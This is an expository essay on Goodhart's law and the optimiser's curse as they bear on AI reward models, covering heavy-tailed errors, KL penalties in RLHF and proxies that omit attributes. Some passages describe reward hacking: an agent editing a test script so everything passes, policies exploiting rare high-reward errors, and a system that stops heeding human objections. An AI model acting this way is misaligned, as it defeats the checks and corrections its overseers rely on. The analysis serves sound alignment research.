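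Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that needs no normal distribution. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. If $\tilde v$ is an estimate and $v$ a true value, then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'},$$

because $i^*$ has at least as high an estimate as $i'$ and at most as high a true value. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side can't average less than zero.

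The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, but the reduction is smaller than Smith and Winkler first reported. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time. The average disappointment is 0.54, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original paper gave 0.22. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post also called by that name, stresses that the error is in the forecast of the payoff and that the decision is not necessarily bad.

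More data reduces the effect. If the publisher averaged four independent scores for each manuscript, the noise variance would fall to a quarter, and an average score of $m$ would imply an expected quality of $0.8m$. A better statistical model corrects the forecast by shrinking high estimates towards the average, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) sums up as "just use Bayes!" Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that one such correction outperformed existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta Platforms. For the publisher, though, shrinkage halves every score without changing the ranking, so it doesn't reduce the regret. Weaker selection would reduce the disappointment only by giving up good manuscripts.

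*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* is half right to object that none of this is really Goodhart's law, on the grounds that the score was an imperfect guide before anyone selected on it and is no worse a guide at the top. An extra point of score still predicts an extra half point of quality there, but the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.71 across all manuscripts to about 0.30 among the top-scoring one per cent. The effect is this mild because the distribution is normal. If very large errors are common enough, score and goal can become negatively correlated among the highest scores, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024).

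### Beyond the range of the data

In an *extremal* Goodhart effect, selection moves the system into conditions where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height is a useful, noisy proxy for basketball ability, and a team that picked very tall players would suffer mainly from regressional effects. But the relationship fails at extreme heights. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.

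Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, *model insufficiency*, the proxy is a simplification that was accurate enough where people fitted it. Suppose $x$ bags of fertiliser increase a field's yield by

$$G(x) = x - 0.1x^2$$

tonnes, but a farmer has only ever used between zero and one bag. A straight line, $M(x) = 0.9x$, fits this range to within 0.025 tonnes, an error that the weather would easily hide. If the farmer then maximises the line, every extra bag looks equally worthwhile. The true gain peaks at 2.5 tonnes with five bags, falls to zero with ten, and is negative after that, while the line predicts 9 tonnes for ten bags.

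The second version is a *change in regime*, where the relationship between the measure and the goal differs from one region to another. Wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Someone who had learned the first relationship perfectly could still be wrong about the wind speed at a very high site.

More data from the ordinary range helps only with the first version, and only if it is precise enough to show the curve. Data from the extremes helps with both versions. So does a better model, such as a quadratic for the fertiliser, if there is reason to trust it outside the range where it was fitted. Weaker selection also works, unlike in the regressional case. A farmer who stopped at two bags would gain 1.6 tonnes, close to the predicted 1.8, but it is hard to know where to stop. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional and extremal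 effects to interpolation and extrapolation, and points out that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

### Changing the proxy without changing the goal

A *causal* Goodhart effect occurs when someone acts on a variable that is correlated with the goal but doesn't produce it. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length.

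To see how selection differs from intervention here, let $X$ be how informative an answer is, and suppose that

$$L = X + \varepsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad Q = X + \varepsilon_2,$$

where $L$ is length, $Q$ is quality, and $X$ and both errors are independent and normal with a variance of 1. Among answers that a model already writes, one extra unit of length predicts an extra half unit of quality. Best-of-n selection on length would therefore improve quality, with the usual regressional disappointment. If training instead teaches the model to pad its answers, $L$ rises while $X$ stays where it was, and quality doesn't improve at all.

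Treatment for Alzheimer's disease may be an example. Researchers found amyloid plaques in patients' brains and developed drugs to remove them. Mateusz notes in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* that the plaques may be only a symptom, in which case removing them might not help the patient.

Acting on a cause that the proxy and the goal share can also weaken the link between them. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two correlated tests, and a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on both tests may rise, so the teaching isn't necessarily harmful, but once every student has those skills, one score predicts the other less well. They also argue that an intervention can cause a Goodhart effect even when the initial conditions were understood correctly. An engineer with a perfect map of wind speeds could build many windmills in the windiest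 place, and the windmills would slow the wind.

An experiment in which raters compared padded and unpadded versions of the same answer would show whether padding works. Even a million more observations of length and quality wouldn't, because the correlation would be the same either way. A correct causal model would also show it, since it predicts the result of the intervention. Weaker optimisation helps with the windmills, because a few would do little damage, but with padding it only reduces the wasted effort.

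### A second agent

An *adversarial* Goodhart effect occurs when another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. Goodhart's banks and the contractors in Texarkana belong here, and so does the story of the cobra bounty in colonial India. British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more snakes. In that story the payment gives people a new reason to raise the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant also model a case without any payment:

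$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X.$$

The regulator has the goal $G_R$ but selects on the measure $M_R$, which also includes an irrelevant trait $X$. The agent has the goal $G_A$, knows how the regulator selects, and chooses in advance which options the regulator will see.

Suppose an employer hires through an agency. The employer wants competent staff but can't tell competence from polish, so it scores each interview as competence (1 or 0) plus polish (1 for polished, −1 for plain). The agency wants to place its friends, who would later steer contracts its way. Half of all candidates are friends, and friends are no more polished than strangers. The agency puts forward only polished friends and plain strangers. These are the candidates for whom $G_A \cdot X = 1$, where $G_A$ is 1 for friends and −1 for strangers, and $X$ is polish.

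Half the people on the shortlist are still friends, so the list looks fair. The friends are the polished candidates, who all score 1 or 2, while the plain candidates all score −1 or 0. An employer who rejects the lower-scoring half therefore keeps only friends, even though the agency never falsifies a score.

Records of earlier hires wouldn't reveal the problem, since polish was unrelated to friendship before the agency chose the list. Records of new hires would, but the agency could then switch to another trait. The employer needs a model of what the agency can do, much as Hennessy and Goodhart's lender needs to know what it costs applicants to alter their characteristics. The employer can't rely on weaker selection, because even rejecting the lower half was enough to cause the problem. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022) didn't cover this mechanism, because the models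 in its experiments were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The paper warns that its results may not hold once models can.

All four mechanisms can occur even when the objective can be specified. The farmer can define yield exactly, and the employer could write down that it wants competent staff who don't steer contracts to the agency, but they lack a measurement or a correct prediction. A gap between proxy and goal leaves room for these effects. An objective that nobody could write down would guarantee such a gap, but a noisy measure of a clear objective also creates one.

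### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, combined Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse into what he calls *Goodhart's Curse*. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains that a powerful agent optimising a proxy $U$ in place of the true values $V$ will tend to choose options where $U$ overestimates $V$, because options the proxy overrates are more likely to be chosen than those it underrates. This happens even if the agent has no wish to do harm. A more powerful agent searches more options and so finds smaller flaws in the proxy.

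Arbital illustrates this with ten actions. Five are worth \$10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard error of \$2. The other five are worth −\$20 each, with a standard error of \$100. All ten estimates are right on average, but about 90 per cent of the time the highest one belongs to a bad action. The manuscript with the top score was the publisher's best choice because every score had the same amount of noise. When the noise varies, selection favours the options the agent knows least about.

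Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction works well in this case. If the agent's prior is that actions are worth \$0 on average, with a standard deviation of \$20, it should multiply the precise estimates by 0.99 and the vague ones by 1/26. The highest estimate among the bad actions, typically \$96, then shrinks to less than \$4, and the chance of choosing a bad action falls from 90 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

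But the correction is only as good as the prior and error estimates it uses. If the agent wrongly believed that one of the vague estimates was as precise as the good ones, it wouldn't shrink that estimate, and the chance of a bad choice would rise back to about 37 per cent. Arbital's main argument against easy fixes is that a wide search will also find flaws like this in the correction.

The same argument applies to an AI system that treats its objective as uncertain and learns more about it. Arbital distinguishes the system's current estimate $U$ from the formal target $T$ that the designers told it to learn, and both of these from $V$. Learning brings $U$ closer to $T$, but it can't correct a difference between $T$ and $V$. For example, if the designers define $T$ by some property of human brains, then early in its learning the system knows little about brains, so it pays attention when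 people object to its actions. A more advanced system scans a brain and finds that $T$, as defined, is highest when people are on heroin. It has nothing left to learn about $T$, so it no longer treats people's objections as evidence, and uncertainty no longer keeps it safe.

The argument shows that optimisation selects for errors, but not that harder optimisation does harm. Arbital acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly stated when the curse applies, and credits Garrabrant with the standard counterexample, a positively correlated normal distribution like the one in the publisher example. Selection there favours overrated manuscripts, but the winner's quality still rises as selection gets stronger. Arbital also points out that an agent maximising human happiness would produce more smiles than usual, while an agent maximising smiles might make vast numbers of microscopic smiling faces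 that feel nothing. So a proxy can be high wherever the true objective is high and still reach its maximum at an outcome with no value.

### Misgeneralised goals and altered rewards

Two other failures look similar to Goodhart effects. In one, *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward function is correct but the system learns a different goal that earned the same rewards in training. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a point for each stain it removes, and all the stains in its training houses are in the kitchen. It may learn to go to the kitchen and scrub. In a house where only the attic is dirty, it would then scrub the clean kitchen floor and get no points. A Goodhart effect at its worst combines a high proxy score with a low true score, but here both are low. The cause is closer to the problem described by the no free lunch theorems, because the training data fitted two goals and the robot learned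 the wrong one.

The distinction is less sharp if we consider how the developers chose the robot's policy. They selected it for its high score in the training houses, which they used as a proxy for performance in all houses. Seen this way, the failure is an extremal Goodhart effect on the choice of policy, even though the reward function contains no error.

*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a different behaviour, which satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. An agent in the *EvilGenie* benchmark that copies the expected answers into its program is gaming the specification, because the test script still runs as written. An agent that edits the script so that everything passes is tampering with the reward.

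Tampering can happen even if the designers wrote exactly the right function, because the number that reaches the agent no longer comes from that function. It is still a causal Goodhart effect if we count the received number as the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form *metric manipulation* and give the example of a teacher who changes the students' grades. To prevent tampering, the designers would have to protect the script or stop the agent from gaining by changing it.

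### How separate the categories are

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the four effects often occur together, and an adversary works by producing or worsening the other three. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that some categories have statistical definitions while the adversarial one depends on agents and their goals, so it is hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. It also argues that the adversarial category is too broad. In a reply, Manheim argues that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this view, "adversarial" describes who caused the failure rather than how the proxy failed.

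Mateusz traces every Goodhart problem to a mistaken belief about causes, and classifies it by whether the mistake concerns which variables affect which, the form of the relationship, or the distribution of the random parts. The fertiliser example is a mistake about form, and the plaques example is a mistake about which variables affect which. He counts a case as a failure only if the results fall short of expectations and the person, on learning this, sees that a different action would have been right. A publisher who correctly expects half the score has made no such mistake, so Mateusz's classification largely excludes regressional effects, as critics of that category wanted. The windmill example is harder to classify, because Manheim and Garrabrant think the engineer may understand the wind perfectly, while Mateusz thinks the engineer's model was incomplete and left out the effect of building.

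Part of this disagreement is about what to call a Goodhart effect, which matters less to someone trying to fix a particular proxy. Suppose a language model's answers have become longer and worse while their reward has risen. The raters may have been inconsistent, the reward model may not have been trained on answers this long, or it may reward length that is only correlated with quality. All three could be true at once. More ratings per answer would reduce the noise, and ratings of very long answers would correct the reward model's extrapolation. To find out whether length itself improves an answer, the developers would have to vary the length while keeping the content the same.

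## How rare large errors decide whether optimisation helps or harms

The publisher in the last section was right to take the top-scoring manuscript, because the noise in the scores was normally distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang start from the same equation and ask what other kinds of noise would do:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

As before, $G$ is the goal, $M$ is the measured score, and $\xi$ is the error. In most of their results the error is independent of the goal, so good and bad options are equally likely to be misjudged by any given amount.

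El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the top fraction $\alpha$ of options by measured score, and write $\rho_\alpha$ for the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among these. They call the Goodhart effect *weak* if $\rho_\alpha$ is close to zero when $\alpha$ is small, and *strong* if it is negative. They describe further optimisation as useless in the weak case and harmful in the strong one. Which case applies depends mostly on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error above $x$ falls as $x$ grows. An error is *heavy-tailed* if this probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

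### The best of a million

Suppose we draw $n$ options whose goal values follow a standard normal distribution, and keep the one with the highest measured score. In one version the errors are also standard normal. In the other their density is

$$\frac{2}{\pi(1+x^2)^2},$$

which has the same mean of 0 and variance of 1 but a heavy tail. Errors above 5 turn up once in about 3.5 million draws from the normal distribution, and once in about 600 from the heavy-tailed one. The table shows the average goal value of the option we keep.

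| Options searched | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

With normal errors, the highest-scoring of a million options has an average score of 6.9, half of which is goal value. With heavy-tailed errors, a million options usually include one or two with an error above 50. The best goal value among them is about 5, so the highest-scoring option is almost always the one with the largest error, and its goal value is close to that of an option picked at random. Searching a hundred options gives a better result because they seldom include a huge error.

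The tail of the goal's distribution also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal and the error both have power-law tails and the goal's is heavier, the correlation between score and goal among the top options tends to 1. An option with an extreme score is then usually extremely good.

### What weak and strong mean

In the simplest weak case, goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. Exponential errors are memoryless, so among options that pass a high threshold, the margin doesn't depend on goal value. If the error averages 0.1, the average goal value of the selected options climbs to 0.9 as the threshold rises, then stays there.

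With a power-law error, worse options tend to pass by a larger margin. Let the density of the error fall as $x^{-\beta}$. Then an option with goal value $g$ that passes a high threshold $m$ has an average score of

$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

With $\beta = 4$ and a threshold of 3, an option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 2 to pass, and such options score 4 on average when they pass. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 3, and those that pass score 4.5 on average. Score and goal value are therefore negatively correlated among the options that pass.

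El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective to be from this. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of $\rho$, selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ may be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99 that fraction is 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top one per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule assumes an evenly spread goal and a power-law error. Applied to the table above, where the correlation is 0.71, it would rule out any selection, although taking the best of a hundred clearly helped. When the goal has a power-law tail too, selection can be far stricter before it becomes counterproductive. In one of their plots this happens only when selecting around the top one in four million.

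The word "useless" also fits one of their weak cases badly. With normal goals and errors the correlation among the top options does fall to zero, very slowly, but the average goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore define the cases by what happens to the goal itself:

| Case | Average goal as the threshold rises | Correlation among selected options |
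|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Approaches its minimum | Not part of the definition |

Under these definitions, the normal column of the best-of-a-million table is benign. The heavy-tailed column is weak, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call that kind of effect strong.

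### Why independent error cannot do worse than chance

The heavy-tailed column falls a long way, but it never goes below zero, the average of an unselected option. This is true of any independent error. Let

$$w(g) = P(\xi \ge t - g)$$

be the chance that an option with goal value $g$ reaches the threshold $t$. A better option needs less help from the error, so $w$ never falls as $g$ rises. Now take two options at random, with goal values $G$ and $G'$. The product

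$$(G - G')\,\big(w(G) - w(G')\big)$$

can't be negative, because the two brackets never have opposite signs. Its average is $2\big(\mathbb{E}[G\,w(G)] - \mathbb{E}[G]\,\mathbb{E}[w(G)]\big)$, so this can't be negative either. Dividing by $2\,\mathbb{E}[w(G)]$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M \ge t] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G\,w(G)]}{\mathbb{E}[w(G)]} \ge \mathbb{E}[G].$$

The same argument covers best-of-n selection if $w(g)$ is the chance that an option with goal value $g$ wins.

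When the error is independent of the goal, a strong Goodhart effect is therefore harmful only in a limited sense. Tightening the selection gives a worse result than stopping earlier, as in the fall from 1.3 to 0.06 in the table, but still no worse than not selecting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot for a power-law error ends at the value the goal had with no optimisation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises their strong case by saying that optimising the proxy becomes "actively harmful", which is true only in comparison with stopping earlier. The outcome can be worse than with no optimisation only if the error depends on the goal.

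### Errors that depend on the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the harm has no limit. Goal values range from 0 downwards, and very bad options are exponentially rare. The error has the same variance and a mean of zero at every goal value, so checking its mean and variance would not reveal the danger. But the tail of the error gets slightly heavier as the goal value falls. As the threshold rises, nearly all the options that pass are those with the heaviest error tails, and the average goal value falls towards minus infinity.

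Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder example, where the goal can't fall below 0. It follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and large errors are more likely when the goal is small. The error on its own has a power-law density that falls as $x^{-b}$ and a smallest value of $\eta$. For high thresholds,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ and a threshold of 100, the average goal is about $10^{-4}$ when $b = 3$ and $10^{-8}$ when $b = 5$. The lighter tail ($b = 5$) lowers the average more because a very large error is then stronger evidence of a tiny goal value. So a heavier tail isn't always worse when the error depends on the goal.

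They also treat goals and errors that are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. The average goal above a high threshold $m$ is then roughly

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

They conclude that dependence doesn't change the benign result, provided the goal varies more than the error. The formula suggests a simpler condition, which is that the measure was positively correlated with the goal before optimisation. The numerator $a + c$ is the covariance between the two, so the goal rises whenever it is positive. If $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the goal falls by a quarter of a point for every point added to the threshold, but nobody would have chosen a measure that was negatively correlated with the goal.

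Outside the jointly normal case, light tails are no protection. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues every value lay between 0 and 1, so the error had no tail to speak of, but it fell on the crash. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, offer a less contrived case. The goal is standard normal, and the measure is exact except for options with a goal value between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise of variance 4. The noise averages zero at every goal value, yet a very high score almost always comes from the noisy middle group. The average goal therefore never gets past about 1, where an error independent of the goal would have let it rise without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limiting value as 0, but high scores favour the top end of the middle group, so it should be 1.)

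This kind of dependence could arise when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose users drift towards whatever it has shown them, and a measure that underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions, the measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while another version had a true score of 56,539. The errors looked heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present these results as suggestive rather than as evidence about real recommenders.

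### Why a KL penalty may not help

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a standard safeguard against a flawed reward model. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $U$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope that a policy close to $\pi_0$ will keep to answers that the reward model scores accurately.

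Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail. If the rewards of the starting policy's answers are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward, however high, and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy meets both. To build one, they choose a high reward $t$ and raise the total probability of answers scoring above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Those answers score more than $t$, so the average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. If their original probability was $q$, the divergence is at most about

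$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{q}.$$

With a heavy tail $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to nothing as $t$ increases.

Suppose a reward above $t$ has probability $t^{-3}$ under the starting policy. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-2}$ adds 15 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting policy. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000,000 from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ also adds 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the rewards were normal with the same variance, adding 15 would require a divergence of 150 nats.

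The new policy behaves almost exactly like the old one but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. If those scores are due to error, people gain nothing from them. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* when the proxy reward is arbitrarily high but the true utility is no higher than at the start. Despite the name, this requires only that the optimisation achieve nothing, whereas Cross and colleagues' catastrophic proxies led to the worst possible state.

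The result is the opposite when the error is light-tailed and independent of utility. The best policy under the penalty is then Cross and colleagues' Boltzmann optimiser, which weights each answer by $e^{U/\lambda}$. Since $U$ is utility plus error, this weight is the product of a utility factor and an error factor, and because utility and error are independent, the error factor has no effect on utility. If utility is standard normal, its average under the best policy is $1/\lambda$, however noisy the reward model is, so weakening the penalty by lowering $\lambda$ increases true utility without limit.

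The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow during training, which might allow utility to grow too. In the example, the answers with rewards above a million have a combined starting probability of $10^{-18}$, so a method that learns from sampled answers would practically never see one. Kwa and colleagues worry more about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once most of the reward comes from occasional hacks, they argue, the most efficient way to get more is to make the hacks more extreme and let the quality of the other answers decline.

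Bounding the reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can create a new misspecification. Kwa and colleagues' example is a trading agent with clipped rewards, which has no reason to care about very large gains or losses. Another option is a different penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, which in one version is

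$$D_2(P\,\|\,Q) = \log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^2\right].$$

Squaring the ratio makes $D_2$ large when a nearly impossible answer becomes merely rare. In the example above, $D_2$ rises from 11.5 to 18.4 nats as the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the reward that a policy can gain, for heavy tails where the chance of exceeding $x$ falls like $e^{-x^\theta}$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. They prove a similar limit for best-of-n selection, where the highest reward grows at most like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. These results limit how far the score can be inflated, but they don't guarantee that any of the increase is real. Kwa and colleagues' results imply that under independent error of this type, if utility has a light enough tail, it still falls back to its starting level at very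 high thresholds.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards that two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, assigned to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also tested Starling on 16,000 sequences written by one of Meta's Llama chat models. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for Pythia on random text and for Starling on the chat model's text. The distribution of Starling's rewards for random text was ambiguous.

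They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text, and the chat model would almost never have written it. A policy that produced it one per cent of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model. Catastrophic Goodhart requires the reverse, a large gain in reward with little divergence.

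These reward models appeared to be light-tailed. But other researchers had already found that optimising a learned reward too hard lowers true performance, which shouldn't happen if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on true utility, though they allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments had them.

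Newer measurements don't settle how common the problem is. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scored 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found that the estimated tail varied widely from prompt to prompt. But they rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. In their model, the share of responses within a distance $u$ of the maximum is $u^{1/\kappa}$, so the share within 0.01 is a tenth when $\kappa = 2$ and one in 10,000 when $\kappa = 0.5$. Their estimate helps in deciding how far to trust the top score on a given prompt, but rewards with an upper limit can't have a heavy tail in Kwa and colleagues' sense. Zhang and colleagues built heavy tails into the rewards for some of their experiments, so those runs test the remedy and don't show how often heavy tails occur.

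### Whether a sample can show the tail

Even a direct estimate of a tail is easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, examined toxicity scores for text from four open language models. The usual method fits a curve to the scores above a high threshold and reports a *tail index*, which is positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential one and negative for a tail with a hard upper limit. Adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28 in a test with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000 prompts.

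Those estimates were also distorted because the toxicity scores were probabilities, which cluster just below 1. This made all four models look strongly heavy-tailed, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale with no upper limit, the indices lay between −0.18 and 0. One pair of models still seemed to differ in tail shape, but only at one of the five thresholds Zhou tried.

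Small samples explain much of this. When the true index is near zero, its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of scores above the threshold. A sample of 2,000 with a threshold at the top five per cent leaves 100 scores and a standard error of 0.1, which is too large to distinguish a light tail from a moderately heavy one. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models with reasonable reliability requires at least 31,400 prompts per model. Even the corrected indices use only the top one per cent of 30,000 completions, or about 300 scores per model, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's protocol requires.

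Zhou finds the corrected results consistent with Kwa and colleagues' conclusion, and notes that their reward scores had no upper limit to distort the estimate. But Kwa and colleagues didn't check whether a fitted tail stayed the same across thresholds, the test Zhou used to catch the last of the false positives in Zhou's own results.

A larger sample would reduce these errors, but strong optimisation can still reach cases outside it. With Cross and colleagues' twenty switches, 10,000 random checks would probably miss a single crash that a search of a million configurations would probably find. Training can reach even rarer cases, since a policy that moves 20 nats from its starting point can put all its probability on answers that the starting policy would give once in 485 million attempts. To predict the errors on those answers, we have to assume that the tail keeps the shape it had within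 the sample, and we can't test that assumption from the sample.

Another problem is that the measurements are of rewards, while the theorems are about the error, which is the measure minus the goal. Nobody can calculate the error without knowing the goal value of each option. If rewards are light-tailed, the errors probably are too, since otherwise extreme errors would have to cancel against extreme goal values. But that doesn't show whether the errors are independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list estimating the tail of the error and testing its independence from the goal as open questions.

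Searching for high-scoring options is better than sampling at random, because it looks where the optimiser will look, and people can then judge what it finds. If the search finds worthless answers with enormous rewards, that proves the reward model is unsafe to maximise. Finding none doesn't prove it is safe, because the search may have been too weak. Kwa and colleagues say there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible token sequences, and they don't rule out that some have rewards high enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart.

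## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

A proxy with no noise can still fail if it measures only part of what the designers want. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes omitting something you care about as one of the most common patterns of failure. When Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot ignored the kitchen, it lost at most one point, because cleaning the other rooms took nothing away from the kitchen. But if time, money or attention is limited, an optimiser can score higher by taking resources from whatever its objective omits.

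### Draining what the proxy ignores

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by $L$ attributes. People's true utility $U$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost function $C$ is also continuous and increases with every attribute. A robot receives a proxy for $U$ that is continuous and increases with some of the attributes but omits at least one. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy score approaches its highest feasible value.

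Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles in some state $s^*$, then every omitted attribute $k$ is at its floor:

$$s^*_k = b_k.$$

To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy score, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so the score wasn't yet as high as it could be.

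For example, let true utility be $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ and let the proxy be $a$ alone. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and together they can't exceed a budget of 100. Both start at 36, which leaves 28 units unused.

| | $a$ (the proxy score) | $b$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| The robot has spent the unused budget | 64 | 36 | 14 |
| The robot is draining $b$ | 94.9 | 5.1 | 12 |
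| Nothing is left to drain | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Utility rises at first because $a$ can increase without reducing $b$. Once the budget is used up, each additional unit of $a$ takes a unit away from $b$. At that point, another unit of $a$ adds about 1/16 to utility while the lost unit of $b$ subtracts about 1/12, and the net loss grows with each further unit. The best feasible state has 50 of each and a utility of 14.1.

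Anyone who tested this proxy early would have found that it worked. But the theorem doesn't guarantee an early improvement, because it allows the robot to take any route. If the robot drained $b$ before spending the unused budget, utility would fall from 12 to about 8.5 and then recover to 10.

### When draining does harm

The theorem doesn't imply that the final state is bad. If both attributes had started at 16, utility would have risen from 8 to 10. If true utility were $2a + b$, putting the whole budget into $a$ would be the best choice.

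Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for conditions under which harm is certain. Their condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or undesirable. The set ignores the floors. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every level $u$, every proxy that omits something and every omitted attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that a floor $b_k$ below $B$ guarantees that utility ends at $u$ or lower. (If the proxy score never settles, utility may recover at times but keeps falling back to that level.)

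Illustrating this requires attributes that can be negative, unlike those in the square-root example. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are like bank balances and still add up to at most 100. Each unit above zero adds 1 to utility, and each unit of debt subtracts 2. If the floor for $b$ is −50, the robot ends with $a = 150$ and $b = -50$, and utility is $150 - 100 = 50$. If the floor is −1,000, utility is −900. If each unit of debt subtracted only 1, compactness would fail, and utility would be 100 wherever the floor was.

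Compactness follows, under some further technical conditions, if the benefit people get from an attribute per unit of resources falls towards zero as the attribute grows. This can happen because people value each extra unit less or because each extra unit takes more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the second case in their example of a recommendation feed. Its designers want ad revenue, engagement quality, diverse content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 and the others at 6, for a total of 16, and nothing can fall below zero. A robot that maximises revenue plus engagement quality can first raise utility to 19.5, but utility ends at 14.1, with no diversity or well-being left. Maximising any other pair of attributes would also end at 14.1. Contrary to what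 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say, the example doesn't quite meet the conditions of the compactness theorem, because a sum of squares does not increase with an attribute that is below zero.

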